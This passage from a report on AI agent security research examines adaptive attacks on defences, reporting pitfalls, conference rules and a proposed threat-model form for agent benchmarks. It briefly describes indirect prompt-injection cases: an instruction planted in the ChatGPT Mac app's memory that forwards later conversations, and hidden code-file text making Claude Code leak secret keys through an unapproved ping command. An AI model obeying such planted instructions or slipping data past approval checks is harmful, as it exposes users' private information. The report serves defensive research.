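| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | Image defences at one conference | 9 | 7, including 1 partly |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | Image defences at three conferences | 13 | 13 |
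| Zhan and colleagues, 2025 | Defences for agents | 8 | 8 |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2025 | Defences for language models and agents | 12 | 12 |

Adding up the last column would not give a reliable failure rate, because researchers who fail to break a defence have less to publish and the two studies from 2025 overlap. Both tested Protect AI's detector and the trick of repeating the user's request after the outside text. The 2018 study is the least selective, because it included every defence at the conference that met its criteria.

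Nicholas Carlini is an author of four of the five studies. A field that relies this much on a few people to find its mistakes will probably find them late, because those people can examine only a small share of new defences.

### Security researchers make mistakes too

Security specialists also overlook attackers, so capability researchers can't avoid all this by leaving attacks to them. Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers published over ten years at the four leading security conferences. All 30 used machine learning for a security task, such as detecting malware or network intrusions. Two reviewers checked each paper for ten common pitfalls, and a third helped settle disputes.

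A journal version of the study, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security*, gives the share of papers where each pitfall was fully present:

| Pitfall | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Data that don't represent the real problem | 60% |
| Training with information that would not be available in practice | 57% |
| Testing only in the laboratory | 47% |
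| Unsuitable performance measures | 33% |
| Missing or weak baselines | 20% |
| Learning from irrelevant patterns in the data | 20% |
| Inappropriate threat model | 17% |
| Inaccurate labels | 10% |
| Tuning settings on the test data | 10% |
| Ignoring how rare attacks are | 10% |

An inappropriate threat model here means that a paper did not consider attacks on the machine learning itself. The 17% is five papers, and the share rises to more than half if papers that partly dealt with the problem also count. This is striking because many of the systems in these papers exist to stop attackers. Every paper had at least three of the ten pitfalls, and the papers discussed only 22% of the instances.

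The reviewers agreed well (0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement) and gave authors the benefit of the doubt. But they chose the 30 papers to represent a range of topics, so the percentages are rough. They contacted 135 authors, and all 49 who replied accepted that their paper might have at least one pitfall.

One of their experiments shows how an unrepresentative dataset can help an attacker. They trained malware detectors on harmless apps from Google's app store and malicious apps from Chinese stores. The address play.google.com became one of the five strongest signs that an app was harmless. When the malicious apps also came from Google's store, one detector's detection rate fell from 96% to 85%. A malware author who knew about this might be able to improve an app's chances of evading detection just by including the address.

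*Chasing Shadows* found similar problems in newer work. All 72 papers it reviewed on language models and security had at least one of nine pitfalls, and the papers discussed only 15.71% of the pitfalls that the reviewers considered at least likely to be present. A missing threat model is not one of the nine, so these results can't be compared directly with the 17% above. One pitfall does involve an adversary, who plants harmful material in training data collected from the internet. That pitfall was present in three papers and likely in another 17, and none of the 20 discussed it.

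The most common pitfall, fully present in 74% of the papers, was failing to identify the exact model. When the researchers ran the same attacks on two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the success rate was 4.6% for one and 16.1% for the other. A paper that names only "GPT-3.5 Turbo" therefore omits a detail that can more than triple the attack success rate it reports. Another pitfall, at least partly present in nearly half of the papers, was assuming that findings about one model hold for others, often larger ones. Readers of the study by Zhan and colleagues could easily make the same mistake.

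### Where the comparison with agents breaks down

Image researchers could agree on a standard test partly because they could agree on what the attacker may do. A typical rule is that no pixel may change by more than 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. The rule is artificial, but teams that use it all place the same limit on the attacker. Text has no equivalent rule, because an attacker can write a short note or a long document, in any language, and researchers have to decide which of these the threat model allows. Two teams that both report adaptive attacks on agents may therefore have searched very different sets of texts.

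Good attacks are also harder to produce for agents than for image classifiers. Anyone can run AutoAttack on a new classifier, but testing a defended agent well has so far required skilled people or a lot of computing. Language models used as attackers may change this as they improve, which would make a norm of adaptive testing much easier to follow.

But there is more reason to study attacks on agents than there was to study attacks on image classifiers. Researchers who looked for real attackers using gradients found little evidence of any, whereas criminals already send emails with hidden instructions for AI assistants. It is also easier to measure whether an attack on an agent succeeded. Zhan and colleagues point out that a program can check whether an agent called the attacker's tool, while judging whether a chatbot's answer is harmful is often subjective.

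Designers of agents also have options that designers of image classifiers lack. They can require the user's approval before an agent sends money, or block its access to private files while it reads the open web. None of the 12 defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* works mainly by limiting what the agent may do. The paper's results are a reason to doubt that prompts, extra training or detectors are complete solutions, but they don't show how well limiting an agent's actions would work. Such limits are closer to the safer programming languages that Williams-King and colleagues recommend as a model.

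If agent research followed the same timetable as image classifier research, adaptive testing of defences would become normal around 2030, seven years after the first attack. One earlier case is a weak basis for a forecast, and agent researchers could move faster because they can borrow a checklist that image researchers had to write. But image researchers overlooked the threat models of the spam era, and language-model researchers went back to fixed tests, even though both groups had earlier work to draw on.

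The biggest difference is that the norm applies to people who claim that a system resists attack. The 2019 guide is written for them, and the rise from almost no adaptive tests to nearly universal ones was measured among defences. There is no comparable evidence that researchers who only reported a more accurate image classifier also began to attack it. The influential papers from 2018 and 2019 that Birhane and colleagues studied still measured performance as average correctness. So image research is a precedent for testing defences more strictly, but not for adding attack tests to papers about capability.

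## Have conference requirements changed what authors report?

Researchers who defend image classifiers began running adaptive tests after others had repeatedly broken their defences. A conference could instead make such a practice a condition of publication. Some conference rules have changed what authors report, most clearly whether they share code, but others have mainly added paragraphs to papers. None of the four leading machine-learning and language conferences currently asks for a threat model in agent papers.

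### What NeurIPS asks of a new benchmark

The natural place to publish an agent benchmark at NeurIPS is the Evaluations and Datasets track, which until this year was called Datasets and Benchmarks. NeurIPS (2026) renamed it to make evaluation itself an object of scientific study. In its guidelines for the track's reviewers, NeurIPS distinguishes eight types of contribution and gives mandatory checks for each. These are the checks for the five types closest to agent research:

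| Type of paper | What reviewers must check |
|---|---|
| Datasets | Valid and complete metadata, access without a personal request to the authors, anonymity, and an automated report on the data |
| Benchmarks | Anonymity, and code or a convincing reason for its absence, plus the dataset checks if the data are new |
| Evaluation methods and metrics | Anonymity, and code or a convincing reason for its absence |
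| Evaluation tools and platforms | Anonymity, and code that reviewers can open and run |
| Studies with people, including red-teaming | Approval by an ethics board or its equivalent, and fair pay |

The other three types have similar checks on anonymity and code. No check for any type concerns an adversary. This is especially odd for red-teaming, the last row of the table, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. A team that hires people to attack an agent must confirm that it paid them fairly, but the checks don't require it to say which real attacker those people represent.

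The metadata must be in Croissant, a machine-readable format for describing datasets. Authors must record biases, limitations, intended uses and sensitive information. A careful author could add there that nobody in the data is trying to mislead the agent. However, NeurIPS (2026) exempts benchmarks that consist only of a test environment and introduce no new data, so some agent benchmarks may be exempt.

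In the track's call for papers, NeurIPS still requires authors to release code when their main contribution is something like a benchmark suite or an evaluation environment. In the reviewers' check for benchmarks, code is only "strongly encouraged", but an agent benchmark with its own environment seems to fall under the stricter rule.

The organisers enforce some of these requirements firmly. After the 2026 deadline, they checked submissions for the metadata file and rejected those that clearly lacked a valid one without sending them to reviewers (known as desk rejection). This rule is easy to enforce because a program can check whether a file exists and has the right format.

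The requirement closest to a threat model is more open-ended. Authors must explain what claims their dataset or evaluation supports, under what assumptions, and with what limitations. One such assumption is that nobody has tampered with the web pages used in an evaluation, and a reviewer could reasonably ask authors to state it. But the guidelines don't mention tampering, so the reviewer has to think of it.

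### Sixteen questions and no attacker

Every NeurIPS paper must also include a checklist of 16 questions, which authors answer with "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and a short justification. The questions cover topics such as proofs, error bars, computing resources, licences and the treatment of human subjects, but none is about threat models or tests under attack.

Authors could discuss an adversary under several of the questions. The limitations question calls for them to state strong assumptions, such as noiseless settings, and what happens when those assumptions fail. The question on main claims covers how far the results should generalise. Security is listed among the possible negative impacts on society, and another question covers safeguards for models or data that people could misuse.

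The questions on impacts and safeguards mostly concern what somebody might do with the research, such as using an image generator for disinformation. An author can therefore write a thoughtful paragraph about misuse without considering indirect prompt injection, in which a stranger might take over the agent by sending an email.

The conference's code of ethics comes closer to addressing adversaries. In its main track handbook, NeurIPS (2026) tells researchers to consider whether applications could open security vulnerabilities when deployed and, if so, to recommend or implement protections. This guidance fits an email agent well. But authors have no separate place to record that they considered the question, so a reader can't distinguish a team that thought about attackers and saw no problem from one that never thought about them.

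NeurIPS desk-rejects papers that omit the checklist, but generally not papers that answer "no" to a question on it. It also tells reviewers to reward authors for being open about limitations. This is a sensible way to encourage honesty, but it means the conference enforces answering the questions much more strictly than the practices they cover. There are partial exceptions, since NeurIPS warns authors in the template that reviewers will react badly to a "no" on whether the abstract matches the paper's contributions or whether an experiment is reproducible.

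### ICML, ICLR and the ACL conferences

ICML requires each paper to include a statement of its broader impact, including ethical aspects and consequences for society. It supplies a two-sentence stock statement for papers whose impacts are the familiar ones of advancing machine learning. Authors who use it acknowledge that their work may have many consequences for society and add that none needs highlighting. They can meet the requirement by copying the statement word for word, though ICML encourages them to consider whether their work needs more discussion.

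The conference's ethics rules make it even easier to omit an attacker. ICML's *Research Ethics* has a category for privacy and security, but its only example is about data that identify people. Authors don't have to deal comprehensively with the risks of unforeseeable or speculative uses of a general-purpose method. A new planning method for agents is general-purpose, so its authors might think this exemption covers them. It shouldn't cover researchers who build an agent to read email, since attacks on such agents are no longer speculative.

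For its 2027 conference, ICLR requires authors to state how they used AI in their work. It only recommends statements on ethics and reproducibility. The suggested topics for the ethics statement include privacy and security issues, but authors who see no ethical problem in their paper can leave that statement out.

The conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which share a reviewing system called ACL Rolling Review, come closest to identifying the problem. Their *Responsible NLP Research checklist* includes a question on whether authors discussed potential risks, and the guidance gives adversarial attacks as an example of a security consideration. The guidance also gives many other examples of risks, including disinformation and the environmental impact of training large models, so researchers could discuss only an agent's electricity use and truthfully answer "yes".

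ACL Rolling Review desk-rejects papers that have no limitations section. It can also desk-reject papers if their authors systematically leave out relevant sections or justifications, or give misleading answers on the Responsible NLP Checklist. A justified "no" on the checklist is acceptable. Only reviewers used to see the answers, but since EMNLP 2025, one of the ACL conferences, the completed checklists also appear as appendices to accepted papers, according to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025). This gives outsiders a chance to catch misleading answers.

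### Conferences already guard against prompt injection

Conference organisers know about these attacks. Some authors have hidden instructions in their papers, hoping that a reviewer's language model would follow them and recommend acceptance. ICML desk-rejects such papers, and its instructions to reviewers said that its chairs would run programs to detect the hidden text. NeurIPS also bans the practice, and ACL Rolling Review desk-rejects papers that try to manipulate machine readers. In February 2026 ICML clarified that it would not penalise hidden prompts that only try to catch reviewers using a language model.

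NeurIPS also advises reviewers to run submitted code inside a container, a virtual machine or a cloud computer with no network access, because nobody has checked the code for vulnerabilities.

So the organisers have a threat model for their own reviewing. The adversary is an author who wants a good review, can write anything in the paper, and may guess that a language model will read it. An agent that summarises documents for a user faces nearly the same adversary, yet the same conference can accept a paper about that agent that doesn't mention any adversary. Ignorance of prompt injection is therefore a poor explanation for the missing rule.

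### Ethics and artefacts at security conferences

Security conferences have stricter rules, but these mostly don't address whether a study considered adversaries either. USENIX Security requires researchers to analyze who their work might affect and how. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) explains that the concern is harm from the research itself, which can expose private information, disrupt services or give criminals new tools.

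USENIX Security made ethics sections mandatory for its 2025 conference. Many authors were unprepared, and the conference rejected over 20% of first-round submissions, presumably before full review, mainly because the sections were missing. For 2026, authors had to attest that they had considered the ethics of their work and had included an appendix of up to one page about it. The chairs could desk-reject papers with missing or inadequate statements. The other three leading security conferences, IEEE S&P, CCS and NDSS, have their own ethics policies, which differ in what they require.

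USENIX's *Ethics and open science policy* also requires authors to share data and code publicly and permanently. Authors who fail to do so lose their place at the conference, even after conditional acceptance. USENIX's *Submission instructions* for 2026 require a committee to confirm that the material is available, but checks that it works and reproduces the results are optional.

An author could satisfy all of these rules without describing an attacker. Many papers at security conferences and at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, describe one anyway because attacks are their subject. But some of the security papers that Arp and colleagues reviewed ignored attacks on their own machine learning.

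| Venue | What authors must include | Closest rule to a threat model |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | Checklist of 16 questions | Consider whether applications open security vulnerabilities |
| ICML 2026 | Impact statement, possibly the stock one | Discuss risks directly associated with the method or application |
| ICLR 2027 | Statement on the use of AI | Optional ethics statement, with security as a suggested topic |
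| ACL Rolling Review | Limitations section and checklist | Discuss potential risks, for example adversarial attacks |
| USENIX Security 2026 | Appendices on ethics and open science | Analyse who might be affected by the research |

### Code sharing after 2019

The best-known success among machine-learning requirements is the 2019 NeurIPS reproducibility programme, which Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2021) describe in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*. The conference asked authors to share code, introduced a reproducibility checklist at submission, and invited volunteers to try to reproduce accepted papers.

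The share of accepted papers with code rose from less than half in 2018 to nearly three-quarters in 2019. The conference accepted more than a thousand papers each year, so chance can't explain a rise of about 25 percentage points. The programme probably helped, but nobody can say how much of the rise would have happened without it, because there was no comparison group and sharing code was becoming more common anyway. All three parts of the programme also began together, so their effects can't be separated.

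The conference achieved this without making code compulsory. Authors also had their own reasons to share it, because other researchers are more likely to use and cite a method they can run. Authors have less to gain from reporting a threat model, and doing so may draw a reviewer's attention to a weakness the reviewer would otherwise have missed.

The count also measures only whether code was available, not whether anyone could run it or reproduce the results with it. This is why the two-stage check at USENIX is useful.

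### The broader-impact statements of 2020

In 2020, NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement on its broader impact, covering both benefits and harms. Authors could instead say that the requirement did not apply to their work. The rule clearly led more authors to write something, since almost none of the earlier papers that Birhane and colleagues examined had mentioned negative consequences.

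Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read a sample of 300 broader impact statements and sorted their contents into themes. They recorded which consequences authors expected, such as effects on privacy, jobs or the environment, and how specific and certain the authors were about them. The statements differed widely on all of these. Some named a group of people and a way the method could hurt them, while others made remarks that would fit almost any paper.

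*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2022) collected the statements from all of the roughly 1,900 accepted papers. It concluded that authors need the right incentives, clear expectations and guidance, and an open process for discussing the results. These conclusions are judgements based on reading the statements, since the study did not compare authors who received guidance with authors who did not.

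Neither study can show whether writing a statement changed anyone's research. Authors typically wrote it after finishing their experiments, so probably few of them went back to change the experiments. The same problem would arise if authors first considered a threat model just before the deadline.

The requirement lasted one year in that form. NeurIPS (2021) replaced it with a checklist and counted any discussion of impacts toward the page limit, which it raised from eight pages to nine. Such discussion had previously been exempt from the limit, but now it competed with results for space. The organisers encouraged authors to use the extra page for societal impacts but could not make them do so. The conference no longer requires a separate section on the subject.

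### Trials in medicine and experiments on animals

Medicine has had reporting rules for much longer. CONSORT, first published in 1996, is a list of what a report of a randomised trial should contain. One item is allocation concealment, which means the people enrolling patients can't know or guess which treatment the next patient will get. Without it, a doctor might steer sicker patients away from the new drug. If a report doesn't mention concealment, readers can't tell whether the trial had good concealment.

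Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012) combined 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials in *Does Use of the CONSORT Statement Impact the Completeness of Reporting of Randomised Controlled Trials Published in Medical Journals?* They compared journals that endorsed CONSORT with journals that did not. Reporting looked better in the endorsing journals on 25 of 27 measures, though the difference was statistically significant on only five. Allocation concealment showed the largest effect:

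| Journals | Trials assessed | Adequately described concealment |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsed CONSORT | 876 | 393 (45%) |
| Did not endorse it | 1,520 | 329 (22%) |

More than half of the trials in the endorsing journals still failed on this item about 15 years after CONSORT appeared. The comparison may also overstate the rule's effect, because journals that endorse CONSORT could have more careful authors and editors, and very few of the evaluations adjusted for such differences.

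A journal can endorse a reporting guideline with as little as a line in its instructions to authors. *Effect of Editors' Implementation of CONSORT Guidelines on the Reporting of Abstracts in High Impact Medical Journals* (Hopewell, Ravaud and colleagues, 2012) examines the effect of active enforcement by editors. It compares 955 trial abstracts published in five leading journals before and after guidelines for abstracts were issued. In the journals whose editors enforced the guidelines, abstracts eventually contained an average of 5.4 of nine recommended items, 53% more than the earlier trend predicted. The journals without such a policy showed no comparable increase. Accounting for the earlier trend makes this better evidence than a simple before-and-after count, but the study covers only five journals, and the editors chose whether to enforce the guidelines.

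*A Randomised Controlled Trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance with the ARRIVE Guidelines* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of a checklist in animal research. The ARRIVE guidelines list what authors should report about experiments on living animals, such as how they chose the number of animals and whether they assigned them to groups at random. The trial covered 1,689 manuscripts submitted to the journal PLOS ONE. For a randomly chosen half, the journal asked authors to complete an ARRIVE checklist, and it handled the rest as usual. Trained assessors then examined the accepted papers, 332 from the checklist group and 340 from the ordinary group, without relying on what authors had ticked.

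No paper in either group complied fully, but full compliance is a demanding standard because the guidelines have 38 parts. If authors reported each part 90% of the time, independently of the others, only about 2% of papers would be complete (0.9³⁸ ≈ 0.02). The results for the separate parts are more informative but nearly as disappointing. Only the description of how the animals were housed and cared for clearly improved, from 52% of papers to 74%.

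With groups of this size, the trial could have missed improvements of several percentage points on any one part. But it was large enough to rule out a big general improvement, and random assignment means the result doesn't depend on which authors or journals like checklists. The trial is the strongest evidence here that asking authors to fill in a form can leave their papers almost unchanged.

### What separates a working rule from boilerplate

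The rules with the clearest effects concerned things that people could check without much judgement, such as whether a paper has a code link or a trial report describes allocation concealment. Broader-impact statements could not be checked this way, because nobody could define an adequate reflection on society that thousands of reviewers would apply consistently.

However, a rule that can be checked has little effect if nobody checks it. Anyone can look up a reference, yet ACL had already accepted more than 100 papers that cited non-existent literature for its 2026 conference before the organisers found them in a final check. Reviewers had caught many other such papers earlier, and those were desk-rejected.

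Enforcement seems to matter most when authors gain little from complying. Abstracts in medical journals improved when editors insisted on it, and few authors will omit the ethics section at USENIX Security after its enforcement in 2025. In the ARRIVE trial, asking authors for a form changed little. Code sharing at NeurIPS is the main counterexample because it rose without a penalty, but authors had something to gain from sharing code. Threat models are more like ethics sections in that authors gain less from including them, so a request alone would probably increase reporting of threat models less than it increased code sharing.

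Enforcement can also lead authors to write only enough to avoid desk rejection, which guarantees that a section exists but not that it is adequate. This has already happened with threat models, as in the checklist answers from *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* described earlier.

Some evidence suggests that help for authors works. In 2024, NeurIPS offered them a language model that compared their checklist answers with their paper before submission. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* reports that authors volunteered 234 papers for the trial. More than 70% of those who answered a survey found the assistant useful, and 70% said they would revise their paper or their answers. These figures are probably higher than they would be for all authors, because the respondents were volunteers describing their intentions. The most common complaints were that the assistant was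 inaccurate or too strict.

The researchers also tried to fool the assistant and found that invented justifications could improve its assessments. A conference that automated the checking of threat models would therefore need to plan for adversarial authors who want to pass without doing the work.

The help that conferences give authors can encourage boilerplate as well as prevent it. ICML's stock statement saves time for authors with nothing to add, but it also lets authors who should have written more avoid doing so. A worked example of a good answer would take longer to adapt and be harder to paste into every paper.

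### How far the medical evidence carries over

Stating a threat model is fairly similar to reporting a CONSORT checklist item. In both cases, authors describe a feature of their study that readers need to know to interpret the result, and they can say "we did not do this" in one sentence. The medical evidence therefore gives some reason to expect that a short, specific and enforced item would lead more agent papers to state whether they assumed benign inputs.

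The setting is less similar. At a medical journal, professional editors can return a manuscript several times until it includes the missing item. A machine-learning conference makes one decision on each paper, on a fixed date, and handles an enormous number of them. With 20,000 submissions, five minutes of checking per paper would take about 1,700 hours. Reviewers are also authors with their own deadlines, and many have never written a threat model. However, conferences can change their rules every year and apply them to everyone at once, whereas CONSORT's advocates had to persuade journals one at a time.

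Requiring authors to run an attack test demands much more than requiring them to add a sentence, and the medical studies provide almost no evidence about demands of that kind. Turner and colleagues measured whether reports described allocation concealment, and a journal can increase the share that do without changing how any trial is run. On the four-step scale from the start of this report, the precedents support the hope that a rule could move agent papers from silence to a stated threat model, but they don't show that authors would then attack their agents.

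## What would a workable threat-model requirement ask for?

A conference could require every agent paper to list the inputs that its experiment treats as trustworthy. Authors would have to describe a possible attacker only if their agent reads text from strangers. They would have to attack the agent and report what happened only if they claim that it is secure or ready for a real inbox.

No leading conference has such a rule, so there is no direct evidence of how it would work. But researchers have proposed most of its parts separately, and a recent review suggests that authors need to be asked precise questions.

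### Security benchmarks that don't state their rules

Even designers of security tests often don't say what the agent must not do. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reviews 80 benchmarks from January 2022 to March 2026 that test the security or safety of agents with tools.

| What the benchmark tells the agent about safe behaviour | Benchmarks out of 80 |
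|---|---|
| Nothing | 49 |
| A general goal with undefined terms | 19 |
| Checkable rules for all tasks | 5 |
| Checkable rules for particular tasks | 2 |
| Unclear | 5 |

One of the general goals is that the agent should not fulfil "anything unsafe", with no definition of "unsafe". A checkable rule is one that a reader can compare with a log of the agent's actions. For example, an airline agent can't help a customer who has already flown part of the trip. Five benchmarks have checkable rules for every task, and all five test agents that do a narrow job, mostly customer service.

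Unstated rules can make the scoring inconsistent. In CRMArenaPro, a benchmark of sales and customer-service work, one task requires the agent to refuse, on privacy grounds, to say whether a sales lead is qualified, and another requires it to answer an almost identical question. Rules also differ between benchmarks. In MobileSafetyBench, agents are supposed to ask the user before sharing any private information, while in MPCI they are supposed to judge whether the social context makes sharing appropriate.

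The review counts rules for the agent's behaviour, not threat models. A designer can describe an attacker precisely and still give the agent no rules. Designers may also leave out the rules deliberately, for example to see whether an agent will refuse to forge a passport when no rule forbids it. But somebody still has to decide which actions count as a successful attack, and readers can't check that decision unless the designers publish it.

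### What the existing proposals cover

Li and colleagues found that 26 of the 45 entries in their comparison of safety benchmarks and related tools omitted a basic fact, such as the number of tasks or tools. They propose that future safety benchmarks report at least eight things:

- the threat model and how much authority the agent has;
- how realistic the environment is;
- a joint measure of safety and usefulness;
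- how often the agent refuses harmless tasks;
- harm, weighted by severity;
- variation between runs, with 95% confidence intervals;
- how they checked any AI judge;
- how the results correlate with capability scores.

The first item leaves authors to decide what a threat model contains. Chu describes an attacker along four dimensions. Position is whether the attacker is an outsider, a user with limited access, or someone who can tamper with the agent's components before delivery. Knowledge ranges from seeing only inputs and outputs to seeing everything inside the model. The goal may be to steal information, change the agent's behaviour or disrupt its service. Persistence is whether the attack is a single interaction or a campaign over many sessions.

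Benchmark designers seem to neglect persistence most. Chu found no benchmark that tests an attack planted in one session and carried out in a later one, although a single author did all the coding. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes such an attack on the ChatGPT app for Mac. A document or website could plant an instruction in the app's memory, and the app would then send all of the user's later conversations to the attacker.

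The paper mainly argues that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce limits outside it, much as an operating system limits what a program can do. Besides the attacker, its threat model therefore covers the actions through which an agent can affect protected resources, who decides which of these are permitted, and which components have to work correctly for the limits to hold.

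One of its examples shows why a list of permissions is useful. Claude Code asked for a person's approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown destinations, but it ran "ping", a routine network test, without asking. An instruction hidden in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and put them into the address that ping looked up, which would send them to the attacker. A threat model that listed only email and web forms as ways for data to leave would have missed this.

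Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, cover the security of advanced AI as a whole. They interviewed experts, held a workshop with 14 participants and ranked possible projects by importance and by cost-effectiveness. Specifications for red-teaming came second for cost-effectiveness, and frameworks for agents' permissions came third for importance. Neither top-ten list includes a project on what research papers should report. The lead author works for a company that sells red-teaming, and two other authors founded it. They disclose this, and independent reviewers checked the recommendations for bias, but the high rank for red-teaming specifications is still weak evidence.

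| Item | Li and colleagues | Chu | *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* | Gekker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's position and knowledge | Part of "threat model", with no further detail | Three positions and three levels of knowledge | Controls pages, documents or tool outputs, with no access to the model's internals | Specifications for red-teaming |
| Attacker's goal | Harm weighted by severity | Theft, altered behaviour or disruption | Any action or data flow that the policy prohibits | Specifications for red-teaming |
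| Persistence | No separate item | One interaction or many | No separate item | No separate priority |
| Agent's permissions | Authority level | No separate dimension | Central to the argument | Third for importance |
| The agent as adversary | No separate item | Not among its six kinds of actor | Yes, the model is untrusted | Threat models of AI attacking its own host, fifth for cost-effectiveness |
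| Results to report | Six of the eight items | None | None | Auditing protocols, seventh for importance |

These proposals are mostly compatible, and a short form could combine Chu's dimensions, a list of permissions and the results that Li and colleagues want. The form would also need to state how many attempts the attacker gets. Li and colleagues want repeated runs, and Chu separates single from sustained attacks, but neither specifies a number. This matters because nearly all the successful attacks in the contests between language models described earlier came after the first round.

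Even with limits outside the model, attack tests are still needed for the actions that an agent's permissions have to allow. An email agent, for example, has to be able to send email, and no simple check can distinguish every message the user wants from every message an attacker wants. Outside limits might make some other attack tests unnecessary. Hong and colleagues examined 126 rules for agents in three narrow jobs and judged that ordinary program code could enforce 93 of them. Of those, 88 needed only simple checks, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. This evidence is limited, though, because an AI model wrote the medical rules and none of the three agents was general-purpose.

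### Three levels of obligation

The obligations could depend on what the agent reads and what the authors claim. The times below are estimates, since nobody seems to have measured how long the work takes.

| Obligation | Who should bear it | Likely cost | How to comply without substance |
|---|---|---|---|
| State which inputs are trusted | Everyone who reports an experiment with an agent | Less than an hour | Write "all inputs are benign" and still promise real-world use in the abstract |
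| State a threat model | Benchmark designers, and authors who present results as evidence about real use when the agent reads outside text | About a page, and perhaps a day for a newcomer | Copy a paragraph about "malicious actors" |
| Test under attack | Authors who claim security, propose a defence or recommend the agent for use with outside text, and companies that sell such agents | Hundreds or thousands of runs, plus skilled labour | Run one old attack that no longer works on anything |

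The statement about inputs would list every source of text, who wrote it in the experiment, and who could write it in real use. For SWE-bench, one entry might read: "Issues: written by GitHub users and followed by an accepted fix; in real use, could be written by anyone with an account." For a theorem prover in a sealed environment, the whole statement could be "no outside text."

*Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has a ready-made list of input sources. It is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Besides what people type, the list includes retrieved documents, tool results, messages from other agents, and the agent's own memory and earlier outputs. Researchers writing a threat model could easily forget the last two because the agent wrote them itself.

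A reviewer can compare the list with the tools the paper describes. If the agent has a browser but the list leaves out web pages, the list is incomplete. The reviewer can also check the abstract, where authors who assume that no web page is malicious shouldn't write that their agent is ready for the open web.

Benchmark designers should write most of the threat model, since everyone who later uses the benchmark can reuse a good one. Those users would only have to report what they changed, such as an extra tool or a new kind of memory. To discourage stock paragraphs, the form could require authors to link each part of the threat model to a part of the experiment or mark it "not tested". Some authors might still choose a conveniently weak attacker, such as one who can write only where the agent rarely reads, but the list of inputs would make this easier to notice.

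An attack test needs two controls to be worth much. Authors should run the same attacks on an agent known to be vulnerable, to show that the attacks can work. They should also give their own agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary request, as AgentDojo allows.

### A complete statement for an email benchmark

Suppose researchers build a benchmark of 100 errands like the one with Dana. Their threat model could fit in a table:

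| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Agent | We name the model version, surrounding software and settings. The agent can read one inbox, read and edit one calendar, and send email to any address. It can't open links or run code. |
| Trusted inputs | The developer's instructions, the user's request and the tool descriptions |
| Untrusted inputs | Everything in incoming emails and calendar invitations |
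| Attacker | An outsider who knows the user's address and which assistant the user has, but can't see the user's mail or the model's internals |
| Goal | To obtain a secret code from one of the user's private emails |
| What the attacker can change | One email or invitation per attempt, of up to 500 words, which arrives before the user makes the request |
| Attempts | Up to ten per errand. The attacker sees any reply and can revise the text. The agent, inbox and calendar return to their starting state after each attempt. |
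| Successful attack | A program finds the code in a message sent to the attacker's address. |
| Not tested | Malicious users, dishonest tool providers, attacks that last between sessions, and cheating by the agent |

The researchers would report benign utility, utility under attack and the attack success rate, each with the number of errands it is based on. For utility under attack, they would use the attacker's first attempt on each errand and count only runs in which the agent finishes the errand without leaking the code. For the attack success rate, they would count an errand if at least one of the ten attempts works.

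The full test takes up to 1,100 runs, 100 without an attack and up to 1,000 with one. If the researchers stopped after one attempt, they would need only 200 runs, but they would have to change the entry under "attempts", and readers would know that the attacker had no chance to learn.

Some of these choices are debatable. Under this definition, an attack fails if the software blocks the message before it leaves, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* takes the same view. But the researchers should also record blocked messages, because these show how often the agent accepted the attacker's instruction. An attacker might have the agent spell the code backwards, which a simple program would miss. Readers can find such weaknesses because the statement includes the program's test for a successful attack.

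### What no successes in 100 tests means

Suppose the attacker fails on all 100 errands. The measured attack success rate is zero, but the true rate could be higher. If the true rate is p and the errands are independent, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295, or about 3%.

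The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. Getting it below 1% takes 299 errands without a successful attack, and getting it below 0.1% takes about 3,000. Li and colleagues use a two-sided interval, which gives a slightly higher bound of 3.7% when no attack succeeds in 100 tests.

A 3% rate is still a problem for someone with a busy inbox, because small chances add up, as in the example of 30 days of hostile pages.

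The calculation uses 100 tests rather than 1,000 because the ten attempts on one errand aren't independent. The errands have to be independent too, so the attacker must start each one without using anything it learned from the others. If the researchers had written only ten different errands and made ten trivial variations of each, the number of independent tests would be closer to ten, and the upper bound closer to 26%.

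The bound also covers only the kind of attack the researchers tried. If a particular language model wrote the emails, the 3% applies only to emails from that model. A skilled person, or a better model released a month later, might find a wording that works every time without contradicting the result. The AgentDojo results for GPT-4o showed how much the wording can matter. The researchers could fairly write that "this attacker's success rate is probably below 3%", but not that the agent is 97% secure.

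### Would the rule produce boilerplate?

Past checklists suggest that some authors would do the minimum. But even a copied sentence about inputs is more useful than one about benefits to society. If an author pastes in "we assume that nobody has tampered with the web pages", and this is true of the experiment, readers learn what the score depends on.

Boilerplate is a more serious problem for threat models, where a vague sentence can look like an answer. The goals in the review of 80 benchmarks show how easily this happens, since "unsafe" and "private" sound like rules but are hard to apply. Questions with short factual answers would help, because "How many attempts did the attacker get?" is much harder to answer with a stock phrase than "Did you consider security?"

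Some authors may also use a stated assumption as an excuse to ignore adversaries. A team that builds an email agent could write that all emails are trustworthy and think that is enough. Reviewers should accept this assumption if the team is studying planning, but reject it if the team recommends the agent to the public, so the rule still depends partly on reviewers' judgement.

### Would it burden small groups?

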